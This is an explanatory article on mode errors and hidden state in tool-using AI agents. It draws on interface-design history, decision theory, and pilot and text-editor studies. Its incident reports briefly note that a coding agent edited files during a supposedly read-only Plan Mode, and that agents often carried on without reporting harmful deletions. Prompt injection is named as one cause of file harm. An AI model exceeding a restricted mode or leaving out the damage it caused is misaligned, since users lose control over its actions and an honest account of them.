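# Mode errors and hidden interface state in tool-using AI agents

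## What mode errors are and how they reach AI agents

A mode error is an action that would have been right if the system had been in another state. Examples include accidentally typing a line in capitals because Caps Lock is on, and pressing the accelerator to go forward when the car is in reverse. Psychologists and interface designers have written about such errors since about 1980. AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by calling software tools in a loop, now make them too, because many of those tools keep state between calls.

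In one reported case, Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, was working in a folder named Builds/Xcode, inside a larger project, when the user interrupted it. The interruption erased the record of the current folder kept by the shell (the program that runs typed commands), and the shell returned to the top of the project. The agent then ran `rm -rf *`, which deletes everything in the current folder without asking for confirmation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists the case among 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In another of the reports, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` at the top of a code repository instead of in its build folder. This destroyed the version history and at least 76 commits (saved sets of changes) that nobody had yet copied to a server.

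The first command was correct as written. In Builds/Xcode it would have cleared out build files, which is presumably what the agent was there to do. Zhong and colleagues sort their reports by whether the model, the surrounding software or the user contributed to the harm. Mode error is not one of their categories, so the collection shows that such cases occur but not how often.

### What counts as a mode

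Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre PARC and later at Apple, spent much of his career trying to get rid of modes. His *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* repeats the definition he published in 1981: a mode is a state of the interface that lasts for a while, belongs to no particular object, and has no role except "to place an interpretation on operator input". The text editor vi has two well-known modes. The l key types the letter l in insert mode, but lecture slides from the University of Alberta show that it moves the cursor one place to the right in command mode. Pressing i enters insert mode, and pressing Escape leaves it.

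In *The Humane Interface* (2000), Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, called an interface modal with respect to a given gesture if its response to that gesture depends on its current state and that state is not the user's "locus of attention".

Tesler's and Raskin's definitions treat Caps Lock differently. Tesler's counts it as a mode whenever it is on. Under Raskin's, the interface is not modal while a typist who has just pressed the key to write a heading is still thinking about it, but it becomes modal once the typist's attention moves to the next sentence. Raskin therefore accepted the Shift key, which works only while held down. He called such states quasimodes and considered an interface modeless if it had no other kind of mode. Raskin's definition is harder to apply, because a designer must guess what the user is attending to instead of examining the software alone,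 but it is closer to the conditions under which people make mistakes. Tesler came close to Raskin's view in practice. He accepted modes in drawing programs when they fit a metaphor such as picking up a brush, and when the current mode is shown where the user is almost certain to be looking.

For tools that an agent operates, a broader definition than either is more useful: a mode is a state of a system that changes what the same command does. By this definition, the working directory (the current folder), the selected database and the account that a program is logged in to are all modes. So is the clipboard, because its contents determine what the paste command inserts, even though cut and paste was the leading example of Tesler's modeless editing. Tesler's own definition excludes the clipboard because it holds the user's text as well as affecting how input is interpreted. Critics at the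 time objected that a user might forget the text in the clipboard and lose it with the next cut, and Tesler answered that a good undo command would bring it back.

A product may also call something a mode when it isn't one. Claude Code has a supposedly read-only Plan Mode, but in three of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users complain that the agent still edited files or ran commands, or could do so, while Plan Mode was active. One user attributed this to Plan Mode being only an instruction to the model, with no restriction on the tools. If so, an edit command did the same thing in Plan Mode as outside it.

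A mode error is a command given as if the system were in one mode when it is in another. In a modeless design, a command has the same meaning whatever came before it. Deleting a folder by its full path, starting from the root of the disk, is modeless with respect to the working directory. For example, `rm -rf` followed by the full path of Builds/Xcode removes only that folder, whichever directory the shell is in.

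### From slips of action to modeless editing

The cognitive psychologist Donald Norman's "Categorization of Action Slips" (1981) classifies mode errors as slips, in which a person forms the right intention but carries out the wrong act. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, find that label problematic because intention and action appear to match. A vi user who presses l to type an l has pressed the key they meant to press, but they have misjudged the situation because they lost track of the mode. The error is therefore partly a slip and partly a badly formed intention. The deletion in the wrong folder fits this account better than Norman's, since the agent produced the command it set out to produce.

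In 1983, Norman drew design rules from these errors. According to *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, a compilation of published guidelines, he inferred that mode errors call for better feedback and advised making the system's state clearly available to the user, ideally in an unambiguous form. This advice keeps modes but makes them visible, whereas Tesler wanted to eliminate them and drove for decades with the licence plate NO MODES.

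Tesler's target was NLS, an editor that many of his PARC colleagues had brought with them from Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at SRI. Outside text entry, almost every keystroke and click in NLS changed the mode, because its commands put the verb first. To delete a word, the user typed D for delete and W for word, pointed at the word, and then confirmed. Between verb and object, the program had to wait in a special state, where a click had a different meaning than it had a moment earlier. Tesler reversed the order, so that the user selects the text first and the command can run at once. Someone who selects the wrong text can select again, and undo repairs a wrong command. Tesler and Tim Mott used this idea in Gypsy, an editor for a textbook publisher, which they finished in early 1975 by replacing the modal interface of an existing editor, Bravo. Apple's Lisa and Macintosh and Microsoft's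 programs later spread this way of working to nearly everyone.

Tesler cites a 1981 comparison by Terry Roberts and Tom Moran in which experienced Gypsy users finished benchmark tasks in two-thirds of the time that experienced NLS users needed. Some defenders of NLS maintained the opposite, that experts worked faster in NLS. The comparison is decent evidence that an editor without modes can still be fast, although the two editors differed in more than their modes and Tesler is not a neutral source. It provides little evidence of how many errors NLS's modes caused, which studies of pilots and computer users have addressed more directly.

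A tool call specifies the verb and its object together, so agents mostly avoid the mode errors that NLS invited by taking them in separate steps. The modes agents encounter come from state that the tools keep between calls.

### What an agent knows about its tools

The word "agent" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic reports that some of its customers use it for systems that operate independently over long periods, and others for software that follows a predefined workflow. Mode errors are mainly a problem for the independent systems, which choose each step and have to keep track of the current state themselves.

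Such an agent consists of a model, which takes in text, and in many systems images, and produces text, and a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which names an operation and supplies its arguments. For example, it might call the shell tool with the argument `cd Builds/Xcode`, which changes the working directory. The harness runs the call, sometimes after asking the user for approval, and adds the result to the model's input for the next call. According to Zhong and colleagues, a session can last up to hundreds of such rounds. The request, the model's earlier calls and their results must all fit into the context window, which is the text the model can process at once. In a long session, the harness may replace older parts with a summary.

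In this loop, the model learns the state of a shell, a browser or a database only from the text or images it receives. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, quotes Anthropic's advice that agents should gain "ground truth" from their environment at each step, for instance from the results of tool calls. This works only if the result contains the relevant fact, and `cd` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. An agent that has changed folder therefore infers where it is from the command it sent and the lack of an error message, and it relies on that inference until a result contradicts it. A person at a terminal can usually read the folder's name on the line where they type.

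The shell or the harness stores the actual working directory. One user in the collection complained that Claude Code was leaving more than 500 temporary files a day on the disk, which its shell tool created to keep track of the working directory and never deleted. These files recorded the directory, but they were outside the text that the model reads by default.

State of this sort is hidden state: it affects a command's result, yet neither the call nor anything the agent has seen reveals it. A mode error does not strictly require it. A tool result may give the folder's name in full and the model may still issue a command that presupposes a different one, which is closer to the lapse of attention that Raskin had in mind. (To speak of an agent's "belief" about a mode is to speak of what its next command presupposes, and implies nothing about an inner life.)

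No single habit would protect an agent whose tools behave inconsistently. In the Builds/Xcode case, the agent acted as if its folder had persisted when it had not. *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir*, by nikiforovall, describes the opposite problem. A `cd` stayed in force for the rest of the session, which Claude did not expect, and the steps that followed used the new folder. A setting now exists to change this behaviour.

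A variable that can be redefined is also a mode. Willison (2026) reproduces a July 2026 statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about a handful of reports in which GPT-5.6, running in the company's programming agent Codex, unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user had given it full access without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can reach. The model had tried to redefine HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to set up a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home folder. A command to delete `$HOME` deletes the temporary folder while the new definition holds and the real home folder when it does not. Sottiaux calls the deletion an honest mistake and does not give the commands, so the model may just have written the wrong name in some of the runs.

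### Errors of other kinds

One can distinguish mode errors from similar errors by asking whether the same command would have done what the agent intended if the system had been in the state the agent assumed. Many disastrous commands fail this test. Willison (2025) records a case from December 2025 in which Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac with a command that listed three project folders and then `~/`, the home folder. That command would have been wrong in any working directory.

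Choosing the wrong tool is another kind of error. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered, Claude Code called Write, which replaces a whole file, instead of Edit, and a backup file lost its table of contents. In another, it gave a tool a parameter that, according to the user, it had made up. In a third, the agent repeatedly took a user's ambiguous feedback on some documents as an instruction to delete. That agent misunderstood the user, but it may have been right about the state of the files.

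Attackers can also mislead a model by planting instructions in a web page or project file that it reads. Zhong and colleagues count this technique, called prompt injection, as a cause in 21 of their 290 reports. An injected command can do what the attacker wants even when the agent is right about the state it is working in. Prompt injection is worth separating from mode errors because a clearer display of the working directory would have prevented none of these cases.

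### Why the operator is only half the cause

Woods and colleagues describe mode error as "inherently a human-machine system breakdown". It requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently from one mode to another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the second edition of their book, likewise attributes it to neither human error nor machine failure alone. For example, a shell that remembers its folder does no harm if the agent knows which folder it is, or if the agent is mistaken but deletes by full path. An investigator who stops at "the model got confused" has therefore explained only the half of the event that a tool designer has less power to change.

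In some cases the tool is clearly more at fault than the agent. *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes*, a 2026 thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, includes a reply that accepts the problem as "a bug on our side". If the folder that the agent's shell was in has been moved or deleted, the next command fails silently or hangs, with no sign that the folder is gone. In another report on that forum, *`Shell` tool does not reliably honor `working_directory`*, the user named the folder in the call itself. Test commands still reported the top of the project as their location, although the session's record later showed the folder that the user had requested. Strictly speaking, this is a defect in the tool rather than a mode error by the caller, who had done what a careful designer would recommend, but leftover state did seem to decide where the command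 ran.

Human approval does not reliably prevent these errors. Zhong and colleagues count 31 reports in which uninformative approval prompts, which show the command but not its effect on the files, played a part. `rm -rf *` looks the same in a prompt whichever folder the shell is in, so a reviewer who also thinks the agent is still in Builds/Xcode has no reason to refuse. Automatic filters that match the text of a command have the same problem. The agent can't be relied on to notice afterwards either. Across harmful file operations of all kinds, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that revealed its reaction. Mode errors are easy to miss because a deletion in the wrong folder succeeds, and `rm` normally prints nothing in either folder.

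## A formal account of commands that depend on hidden state

E(c, s) is the effect of a command c when the true state of the system is s. In the Builds/Xcode case, c was `rm -rf *`, which empties the build folder if the shell is in Builds/Xcode (s₁) but empties the whole project if the shell is at the top of the project (s₂). As far as the user's report shows, the agent had seen nothing that indicated which state the system was in.

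For an agent with a given record of calls and results, a command c is mode-sensitive if two states s₁ and s₂ both fit the record, the effects E(c, s₁) and E(c, s₂) differ, and the difference makes one of them wrong for the task. The effect includes whatever the command prints, since reading the wrong settings file can mislead an agent and do as much harm as overwriting it. The command `pwd`, which prints the name of the working directory, can print different text in s₁ and s₂, but it is not mode-sensitive because each output is correct for its state.

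The working directory is a mode regardless of what the agent knows, but mode sensitivity also depends on the record and the task. If the agent had just run `pwd` and read that it was at the top of the project, s₁ would no longer have fitted the record, and `rm -rf *` would have been a plain mistake. An agent can create a scratch file for its own notes in any folder, but the folder matters if another program is going to look for the file.

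In this notation, an agent makes a mode error when it issues c as if the state were s₁, wanting the effect E(c, s₁), and gets a different effect because the true state is not s₁. If the command is mode-sensitive, even an agent that makes perfect use of its record can make this error. Better tool output can prevent errors that come from gaps in the record, but not those an agent makes by overlooking what the record already contains.

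### Hidden state in decision theory

A Markov decision process models repeated choice mathematically, using a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent never sees the state, only observations that depend on it. Researchers now routinely describe language-model agents this way. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), the true state includes database contents and the user's preferences, and the observations are tool output and the user's messages. The paper's transition function maps a state and an action to the next state, as E does, but omits the printed output.

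Showing the agent the full state is rarely possible. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes an agent in a company's digital workspace, where the state may consist of millions of files, service configurations and system logs. That is too much for a context window, and the agent lacks permission to read some of it. But to avoid a mode error, the agent needs only the few facts that its next command depends on.

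The agent instead has a belief state, which is an estimate of the current state. In *PABU* (2026), the agent builds this estimate from partial observations and its own past actions. *Recursive Semantic Divergence* treats the whole session history as the belief state. This assumption is generous, because no estimate made from the history can contain more information than the history itself, and most agents do not have all of it. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) assumes that an agent can see only a bounded window of its past interactions. A command can therefore become mode-sensitive when the line that named the folder drops out of the window, even if nothing outside the agent changes.

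*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) splits an agent's work into belief tracking and action selection, and measures a belief's quality by the probability it assigns to the true state. In these terms, an agent makes a mode error when it tracks the state poorly and then chooses an action that is sound given what it believes.

Older research on robots and learning programs calls this problem perceptual aliasing, in which situations look the same but require different responses. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, illustrates it with a robot that can see only forward but should back up if there is a battery charger behind it. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, showed how aliasing harms a program that learns from rewards. In their example, eight positions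 form a row with a reward at the right-hand end, so moving right is always correct, but the program's sensors report the third and sixth positions as the same place. The program has to give that place a single value, which is too high for the third position and too low for the sixth. In the fourth position it then learns to step back to the third, because the merged place seems closer to the reward than the fifth position does. Even a program that starts with the correct policy drifts away from it and never settles on another.

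That program chose its moves from its current input alone. A language-model agent that counted its steps could tell the third position from the sixth, unless something moved it between steps without appearing in the record, as the interruption seems to have done in the Builds/Xcode case.

Whitehead and Ballard's other example, a simulated robot that handles coloured blocks, is closer to tool use. The robot has an action marker, a pointer to some object, and its placing command puts a block on whatever the marker points at. Separate commands move the marker, for instance to a red object. If there is no red object, that command fails and the marker stays where it was. A shell works the same way. `cd` sets the folder that later commands use, and a failed `cd` leaves the folder unchanged. Whitehead and Ballard count moving the action marker as an action on the world, although no block moves,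 because it affects what the robot's other actions can do. The same reasoning applies to `cd` and to any other setter tool, a tool that only changes how later calls are interpreted.

Using markers to point at a few relevant objects kept the robot's input down to 20 bits. Referring to a block as the top of the stack, instead of by a fixed name, also made its role in the task explicit. Relative file paths have a similar advantage, since a build script that uses them works in any copy of the project.

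### Modes that the controller cannot see

Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the general model to something closer to the everyday idea of a mode. In their hidden-mode Markov decision process, the agent can observe the state, but how the state responds to actions depends on a mode the agent can't observe. An elevator controller, for example, can detect where the cars are and which buttons people have pressed, but it has to infer from the pattern of requests whether it is the morning rush, the evening rush or neither.

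Any such process can be rewritten as a POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of a mode and a visible state, but the POMDP is harder to learn. Choi and colleagues' test problem, a pair of traffic lights on a partly blocked road, has eight visible states, three modes and two actions. By their formulas, the hidden-mode version has 393 parameters to learn and the equivalent POMDP has 1,152. Their learning method also ran much faster on the hidden-mode version and needed less data. The hidden-mode version is easier to learn because there are few modes, which suggests that an agent will also find it easier to track a tool with two or three modes than one in which anything may have changed.

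Choi and colleagues assume that the controller's actions do not affect the mode. This holds in the elevator example, where nothing the controller does brings on the evening rush, but it fails for tool-using agents, which frequently change their own working directory. An interruption or a restart can also change it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will not hold everywhere, and say that the modes would then need their own decision process, with transitions that depend on the agent's actions. *Breaking Feedback-Blindness* (2026) uses the term "regime uncertainty" for a similar situation, in which the same observation can call for different actions depending on how the environment has responded to earlier ones. An agent can often check its current state directly, for example by calling `pwd`, whereas the elevator controller has to infer the mode from traffic.

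### Degani's cruise control

Asaf Degani, a human-factors researcher, developed a way to find mode problems in a design before they cause an accident. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a version that represents the environment, the user's task, the controls, the displays and the machine as five state diagrams. A state diagram has a box for each state and an arrow for each event that leads from one state to another. The five diagrams run at the same time, and an event in one can trigger a change in the next. The analyst then compares what the machine may do with what the user could predict from the display, looking for states that look the same on the display but in which the machine responds differently.

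Their worked example is an incident that happened to Degani. He was driving on a highway on a rainy night, in traffic moving at 40 miles per hour, and set the cruise control to that speed. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control. The ramp ran downhill and then up to a curve at a busy intersection, so he took his foot off the pedal to slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over with an unexpected jolt, and the car ran out of control into the intersection, which was empty at that late hour.

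Andre and Degani divide control of the car's speed into five levels. The last column of the table applies their diagram to the action whose result surprised him.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver | What follows if the driver releases the gas pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls speed | The car keeps slowing |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Controls speed | The car keeps slowing |
| 3 | On, speed stored, disengaged by the brake | Controls speed | The car keeps slowing |
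| 4 | On, speed set, engaged | Overrides it with the gas pedal | The car slows to the set speed, then the cruise control takes over |
| 5 | On, speed set, engaged and active | Idle | The driver's foot is already off the pedal |

Switching the system on took the car from level 1 to level 2, and pressing the set-speed button took it straight to level 5. When Degani pressed the gas pedal, the car went to level 4 and stayed there for ten miles. After he released the pedal, the car returned to level 5 when it reached the set speed. That return is the only transition in the diagram that the machine makes automatically.

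Drivers can confuse levels 2 and 4 because the switches are in the same position at both, and this car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. If c is releasing the pedal, E(c, level 2) is that the car keeps slowing down, and E(c, level 4) is that it holds 40 into a curve. Andre and Degani stress that even a driver who understood the system completely and accurately could not have told from the controls which would happen. Teaching people how cruise control works would therefore not have removed the ambiguity, but an indicator light would have.

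Andre and Degani require a display to be sufficient by itself, so that nobody has to keep a mental log. Their analysis deliberately excludes memory, even though Degani had pressed the set-speed button himself and needed only to remember it. An agent's context window often contains the call that changed the mode, so this requirement may seem too strict for agents. However, the call can be hundreds of steps back, and an automatic transition like the one from level 4 to level 5 leaves no call to remember. The requirement seems sensible for long sessions, though burdensome for short ones.

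The method carries over easily to a shell, with one box for "in Builds/Xcode" and another for "at the top of the project". One arrow between them is `cd`, and another is the user's interruption. If neither prints anything, the agent sees the same display in both states, but `rm -rf *` has very different effects. Printing the current folder with every result would let the agent tell them apart.

Larger systems are harder to draw. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, describe the status of a complex system as a vector that lists the active mode of each component. A hypothetical session with ten possible folders, three accounts and two databases has 60 combinations. An analyst would do better to start from the few commands that can do serious damage and ask which components each one depends on. Degani and colleagues also warn that even people who know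 the mode may misunderstand how the machine behaves in it or fail to foresee the result of the next transition. In this notation, they know s but are wrong about E. The agent that did not expect a `cd` to stay in force for the rest of the session had this problem.

### Which commands are exposed

A command's form often shows that its effect depends on hidden state. Relative commands, such as deleting `build`, moving up one folder or raising a limit by 10, start from the system's current state. The absolute versions give the full path or set the limit to 60.

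A toggle turns a feature off if it was on and on if it was off. A command that sets the feature to "off" has the same result from either starting point. It is also idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. This matters when a reply is lost and the agent tries again, because a second toggle undoes the first. An agent that is wrong about the starting setting will also be wrong after every later toggle, until it sees the actual setting.

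Other commands don't name their target and act on whatever is currently selected. Andre and Degani describe a universal remote control that operates a television, a video recorder, a stereo and a cable box. Someone watching a film gets a phone call and presses "mute", but nothing happens because the last device button they pressed was the recorder's. The remote has no display, so the only way to know its mode is to remember which device button was pressed last. This error is harmless because "mute" does nothing on the recorder. A command to delete the table `customers` from the selected database is more dangerous, because a test database and a live one probably both have a table with that name.

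A command may depend on one piece of hidden state but not another. The folder that a full path refers to does not depend on the working directory, but it does depend on which computer the agent is logged in to, and two servers with the same setup will both have a folder at that path. A path that starts with `$HOME` changes meaning if that variable changes, as the Codex deletions may illustrate.

The absolute form is not always better, either. If a colleague raises a limit from 50 to 80 while an agent is working, and the agent then sets it to 60, it overwrites the colleague's change, whereas adding 10 would have kept it.

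### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that an agent is wrong about the relevant mode on a fraction p of its calls, that acting on the wrong belief causes a loss L, and that checking first causes a loss k. Without a check, the expected loss per call is pL. A perfect check replaces that with k, so checking is worthwhile when pL is greater than k, or equivalently when L is greater than k/p.

The following figures are invented for illustration. If the probability of an error, p, is 0.5% and a check takes three seconds, checking saves time on average whenever an error would lose more than ten minutes. It is therefore worth checking before deleting a folder that holds a day's work, but not before running a quick test, which would waste perhaps a minute if run in the wrong folder.

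Real checks are imperfect because the agent may misread the result, or the state may change between the check and the command. Let d be the share of wrong beliefs that the check catches, f the chance of a false alarm when the belief is right, and a the time lost to each false alarm. Checking is worthwhile when pdL is greater than k + (1 − p)fa. If the check catches 90% of errors, raises a false alarm 1% of the time, and each false alarm wastes a minute, the threshold for L rises from ten minutes to about 13.

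An agent cannot easily apply the formula by itself, because p is the rate at which it is actually wrong. An agent about to make a mode error may be entirely confident about the mode, and if it estimated p from its own doubt, it would skip the check when it most needed one. (The measure of belief quality in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* has the same limitation, since calculating it requires knowing the true state.) It is safer to decide whether to check based on the command, because its form and the damage it could do are clear in advance, whatever the agent believes about its current folder.

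At an error rate of 0.5% per call, the chance of at least one error in 200 independent calls is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 20,000 calls. Checking before every call would add ten minutes to the session. If only five of the calls delete or overwrite anything, checking before those five would add 15 seconds.

The calls in a real session are not independent, since an agent that has lost track of its folder is likely to be wrong on the next call too. Suppose the errors come in runs of ten calls, with the same overall rate. The 200 calls then behave like 20 independent blocks, and the chance of any error falls to about 10%. However, a session that goes wrong contains about ten bad calls instead of one or two. This favours checking after events that may have changed the mode, such as an interruption or a failed `cd`, because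 one check can prevent a whole run of errors.

### What naming the target changes

An agent that names the target in the call does not need to know the mode, but it must get the name right. Let q be the probability that it gets the name wrong. If a wrong name does as much harm as a wrong mode, naming the target is better only when q is smaller than p.

Naming the wrong target often does less harm than running a command in the wrong folder. The wrong folder always exists, but a mistyped path usually doesn't, so the command does nothing (`rm -rf` will not even report the problem). Suppose, again with invented figures, that q is 1% and that one wrong path in ten happens to exist. The rate of harmful calls is then 0.1%, and the chance of at least one in 200 calls drops from 63% to 18%. But if the targets are customer records numbered from 1 to 5,000, almost any wrong number belongs to a real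 customer, so the rate of harmful calls is close to 1% and the chance over 200 calls rises to about 87%. Whether naming helps therefore depends partly on how the tool's designer chooses the names.

Explicit names do not prevent every error. An agent that mistakes the live database for the test one will spell out the live one's name correctly and delete it, and the command that deleted most of the files on a user's Mac explicitly named the home folder. Even so, an explicit name lets a human reviewer see the target and object to it, which `rm -rf *` does not. A call can also state the condition it relies on, so that the tool tests it at the moment it acts. Such a precondition requires no extra call and leaves no time for the state to change between the check and the action.

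## What studies of pilots and computer users found

Much of the best evidence on how people lose track of modes comes from airline cockpits. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how pilots use the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they first collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by the system and watched crews learning to use it, then designed a simulated flight around the situations that had caused trouble.

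### Twenty pilots in a Boeing 737 trainer

Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control while an observer took notes. Fourteen pilots had flown aircraft with similar automation, for an average of 1,011 hours, and the other six were just finishing their training on it. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the group had much more trouble with rare situations.

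Just before takeoff, each pilot had to say how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle automatically moves the throttle levers towards takeoff thrust, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect it, or they will move forward again. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Pulling the levers back therefore has different effects in the two modes, and the aircraft switches from one to the other without any command from the pilot.

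Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines' thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 of these pilots (65% of the 20) did not know that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust. The other three knew, but noticed their omission only when asked about the autothrottle directly. The remaining four pilots gave the right answer at once, although one of them thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

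Other questions about the automation also gave many of the pilots trouble.

| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle when aborting a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name both of the main thrust indications that appear during takeoff | 5 |
| Give the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode once the aircraft is locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 |
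| Explain how the system holds its speed in one type of programmed descent | 9 |
| Say where that descent ends | 12 |

Seven pilots could not name any way to leave approach mode. Six wrongly expected that pressing the approach key again would switch it off. If another aircraft is in the way, a crew may have to leave the mode immediately, with no time to try methods that don't work.

At about 3,000 feet, the simulator also cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that the glideslope marker and the guidance bars disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

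The takeoff result is limited as evidence because the pilots answered a question instead of aborting a takeoff. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt that they would have done so, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. The sample was also small, and four correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%.

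In another of their studies, which Victor Riley described in a 2005 article for Aviation Today, eighteen pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator had to fly the manoeuvre, abandoning a landing from below 100 feet. Above that height, pushing the throttle lever to its go-around position selects a mode in which the autothrottle sets the thrust. Below it, the autothrottle disengages and the same lever position commands full thrust. Only one pilot climbed without going too fast for the extended flaps, and he did it by switching off all the automation. Five reached the aircraft's maximum operating speed near the ground.

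The results show that experienced professionals can use a system successfully for hundreds of hours without understanding some of its modes. They don't measure how often mode errors occur on an ordinary flight, because Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected pilots to find difficult.

### Why pilots lose track

Sarter and Woods attribute the problems to wrong or incomplete ideas about how the automation works (faulty mental models) and to displays that make it hard to tell what it is doing (opaque indications).

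Gaps in pilots' mental models are unsurprising. According to Aviation Today, a NASA study found 289 rules for transitions between the vertical modes of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, fewer than half of which appeared in the pilots' training material. Some rules also contradict what a pilot would expect. On the MD-80, pilots nearing their selected altitude sometimes adjusted the rate of climb to level off more smoothly. This put the aircraft into vertical speed mode, which has no target altitude, so the system discarded the selected altitude and a number of aircraft flew past it. Pilots had no reason to think that climbing more gently would cancel the instruction to level off, although the rule made sense to engineers because a constant rate of climb does not involve a target.

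Pilots can make errors even when the mode indications are correct. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers made the vertical mode change without a command from the pilot. The cockpit display showed every change in the normal way, yet 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended flight path.

Poor indications also keep mental models from improving, because a pilot who can't see what the automation did, or why, can't learn from the experience. After the simulated flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that pilots get by with a few familiar methods and so rarely come across the gaps in their knowledge. If they are right, surveys that ask pilots how well they understand the system will underestimate the problem.

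The three pilots who knew about the autothrottle but left it out of their answer had a different problem, called inert knowledge. They could state the fact when asked but did not use it when the situation required it. A written test would not have revealed this problem. Sarter and Woods therefore recommend that pilots practise in realistic situations instead of just learning more facts.

Experience helped with some things. Five of the six pilots in training, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots, at least once entered a new target, such as an altitude, and then forgot to activate a mode that would make the aircraft pursue it. The experienced pilots also adapted their methods better to the situation. When they had to join a radio course soon after takeoff, 13 of them used the knobs and buttons on the front panel, while five of the six in training programmed the computer. Using the panel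 takes less time and attention, and the modes selected there tend to respond only to the pilot's direct commands.

### Modes that change by themselves

Early research on mode errors dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user acted. A flight management system can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep it out of danger. For example, if a pilot in vertical speed mode sets too steep a climb, the 737's system switches to another mode to maintain a safe airspeed.

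This makes the operator's job harder in two ways. With a word processor, losing track of the mode does no harm until the user presses a key, but a pilot can cause harm by failing to intervene. The pilot also has to anticipate what the automation will do next, so mode awareness, as Sarter and Woods use the term, includes this as well as knowing the current mode.

Even a pilot's deliberate command can change the mode as a side effect. Sarter and Woods discuss the crash of an A320 at Bangalore, in which the aircraft had entered open descent, a mode where the engines idle and the automation ignores any programmed altitude limits. One way to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was that close, and so had no reason to expect or look for a mode change. The crew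 discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Having two pilots adds another difficulty, because either can change a mode without the other's agreement. Each therefore has to track the other's commands as well as the automation.

### Experiments with text editors

Cockpits differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of one design choice, but experiments with text editors have come closer. In 1986, Monk tested a system with two modes in which each keystroke made a sound at a pitch that depended on the mode. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) reports that this reduced mode errors by a third. Monk chose sound because people don't always look at the screen while they work. However, the sound came only when the user pressed a key, so it could reveal a wrong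 mode only after the first wrong keystroke, which is soon enough for typing but would be too late for a command that deletes a folder.

Sellen and colleagues tried to let users know which mode they were in before they acted. They had 12 expert users of vi and 12 people who had never used it work in a simplified version of the editor. Participants had to move through a text and insert the string "errorerror" after each of 75 words in capitals. Every few seconds, a second computer beeped until they turned to it and clicked a numbered button, which made it easy to forget which mode the editor was in.

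Each participant worked under four conditions. In two, they switched modes with vi's usual keys, i and Escape. In the other two, they held down a foot pedal while inserting text. With each method, the screen turned dark pink during insertion in one condition and stayed white in the other.

Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. The method of switching accounted for 11 to 16% of the variation in errors, depending on how strictly Sellen and colleagues counted them, and the screen colour accounted for 4 to 5%. Participants also resumed editing sooner after an interruption when they used the pedal, which suggests that they spent less time working out which mode they were in. The screen colour did not affect that delay, and it did not further reduce errors among experts using the pedal.

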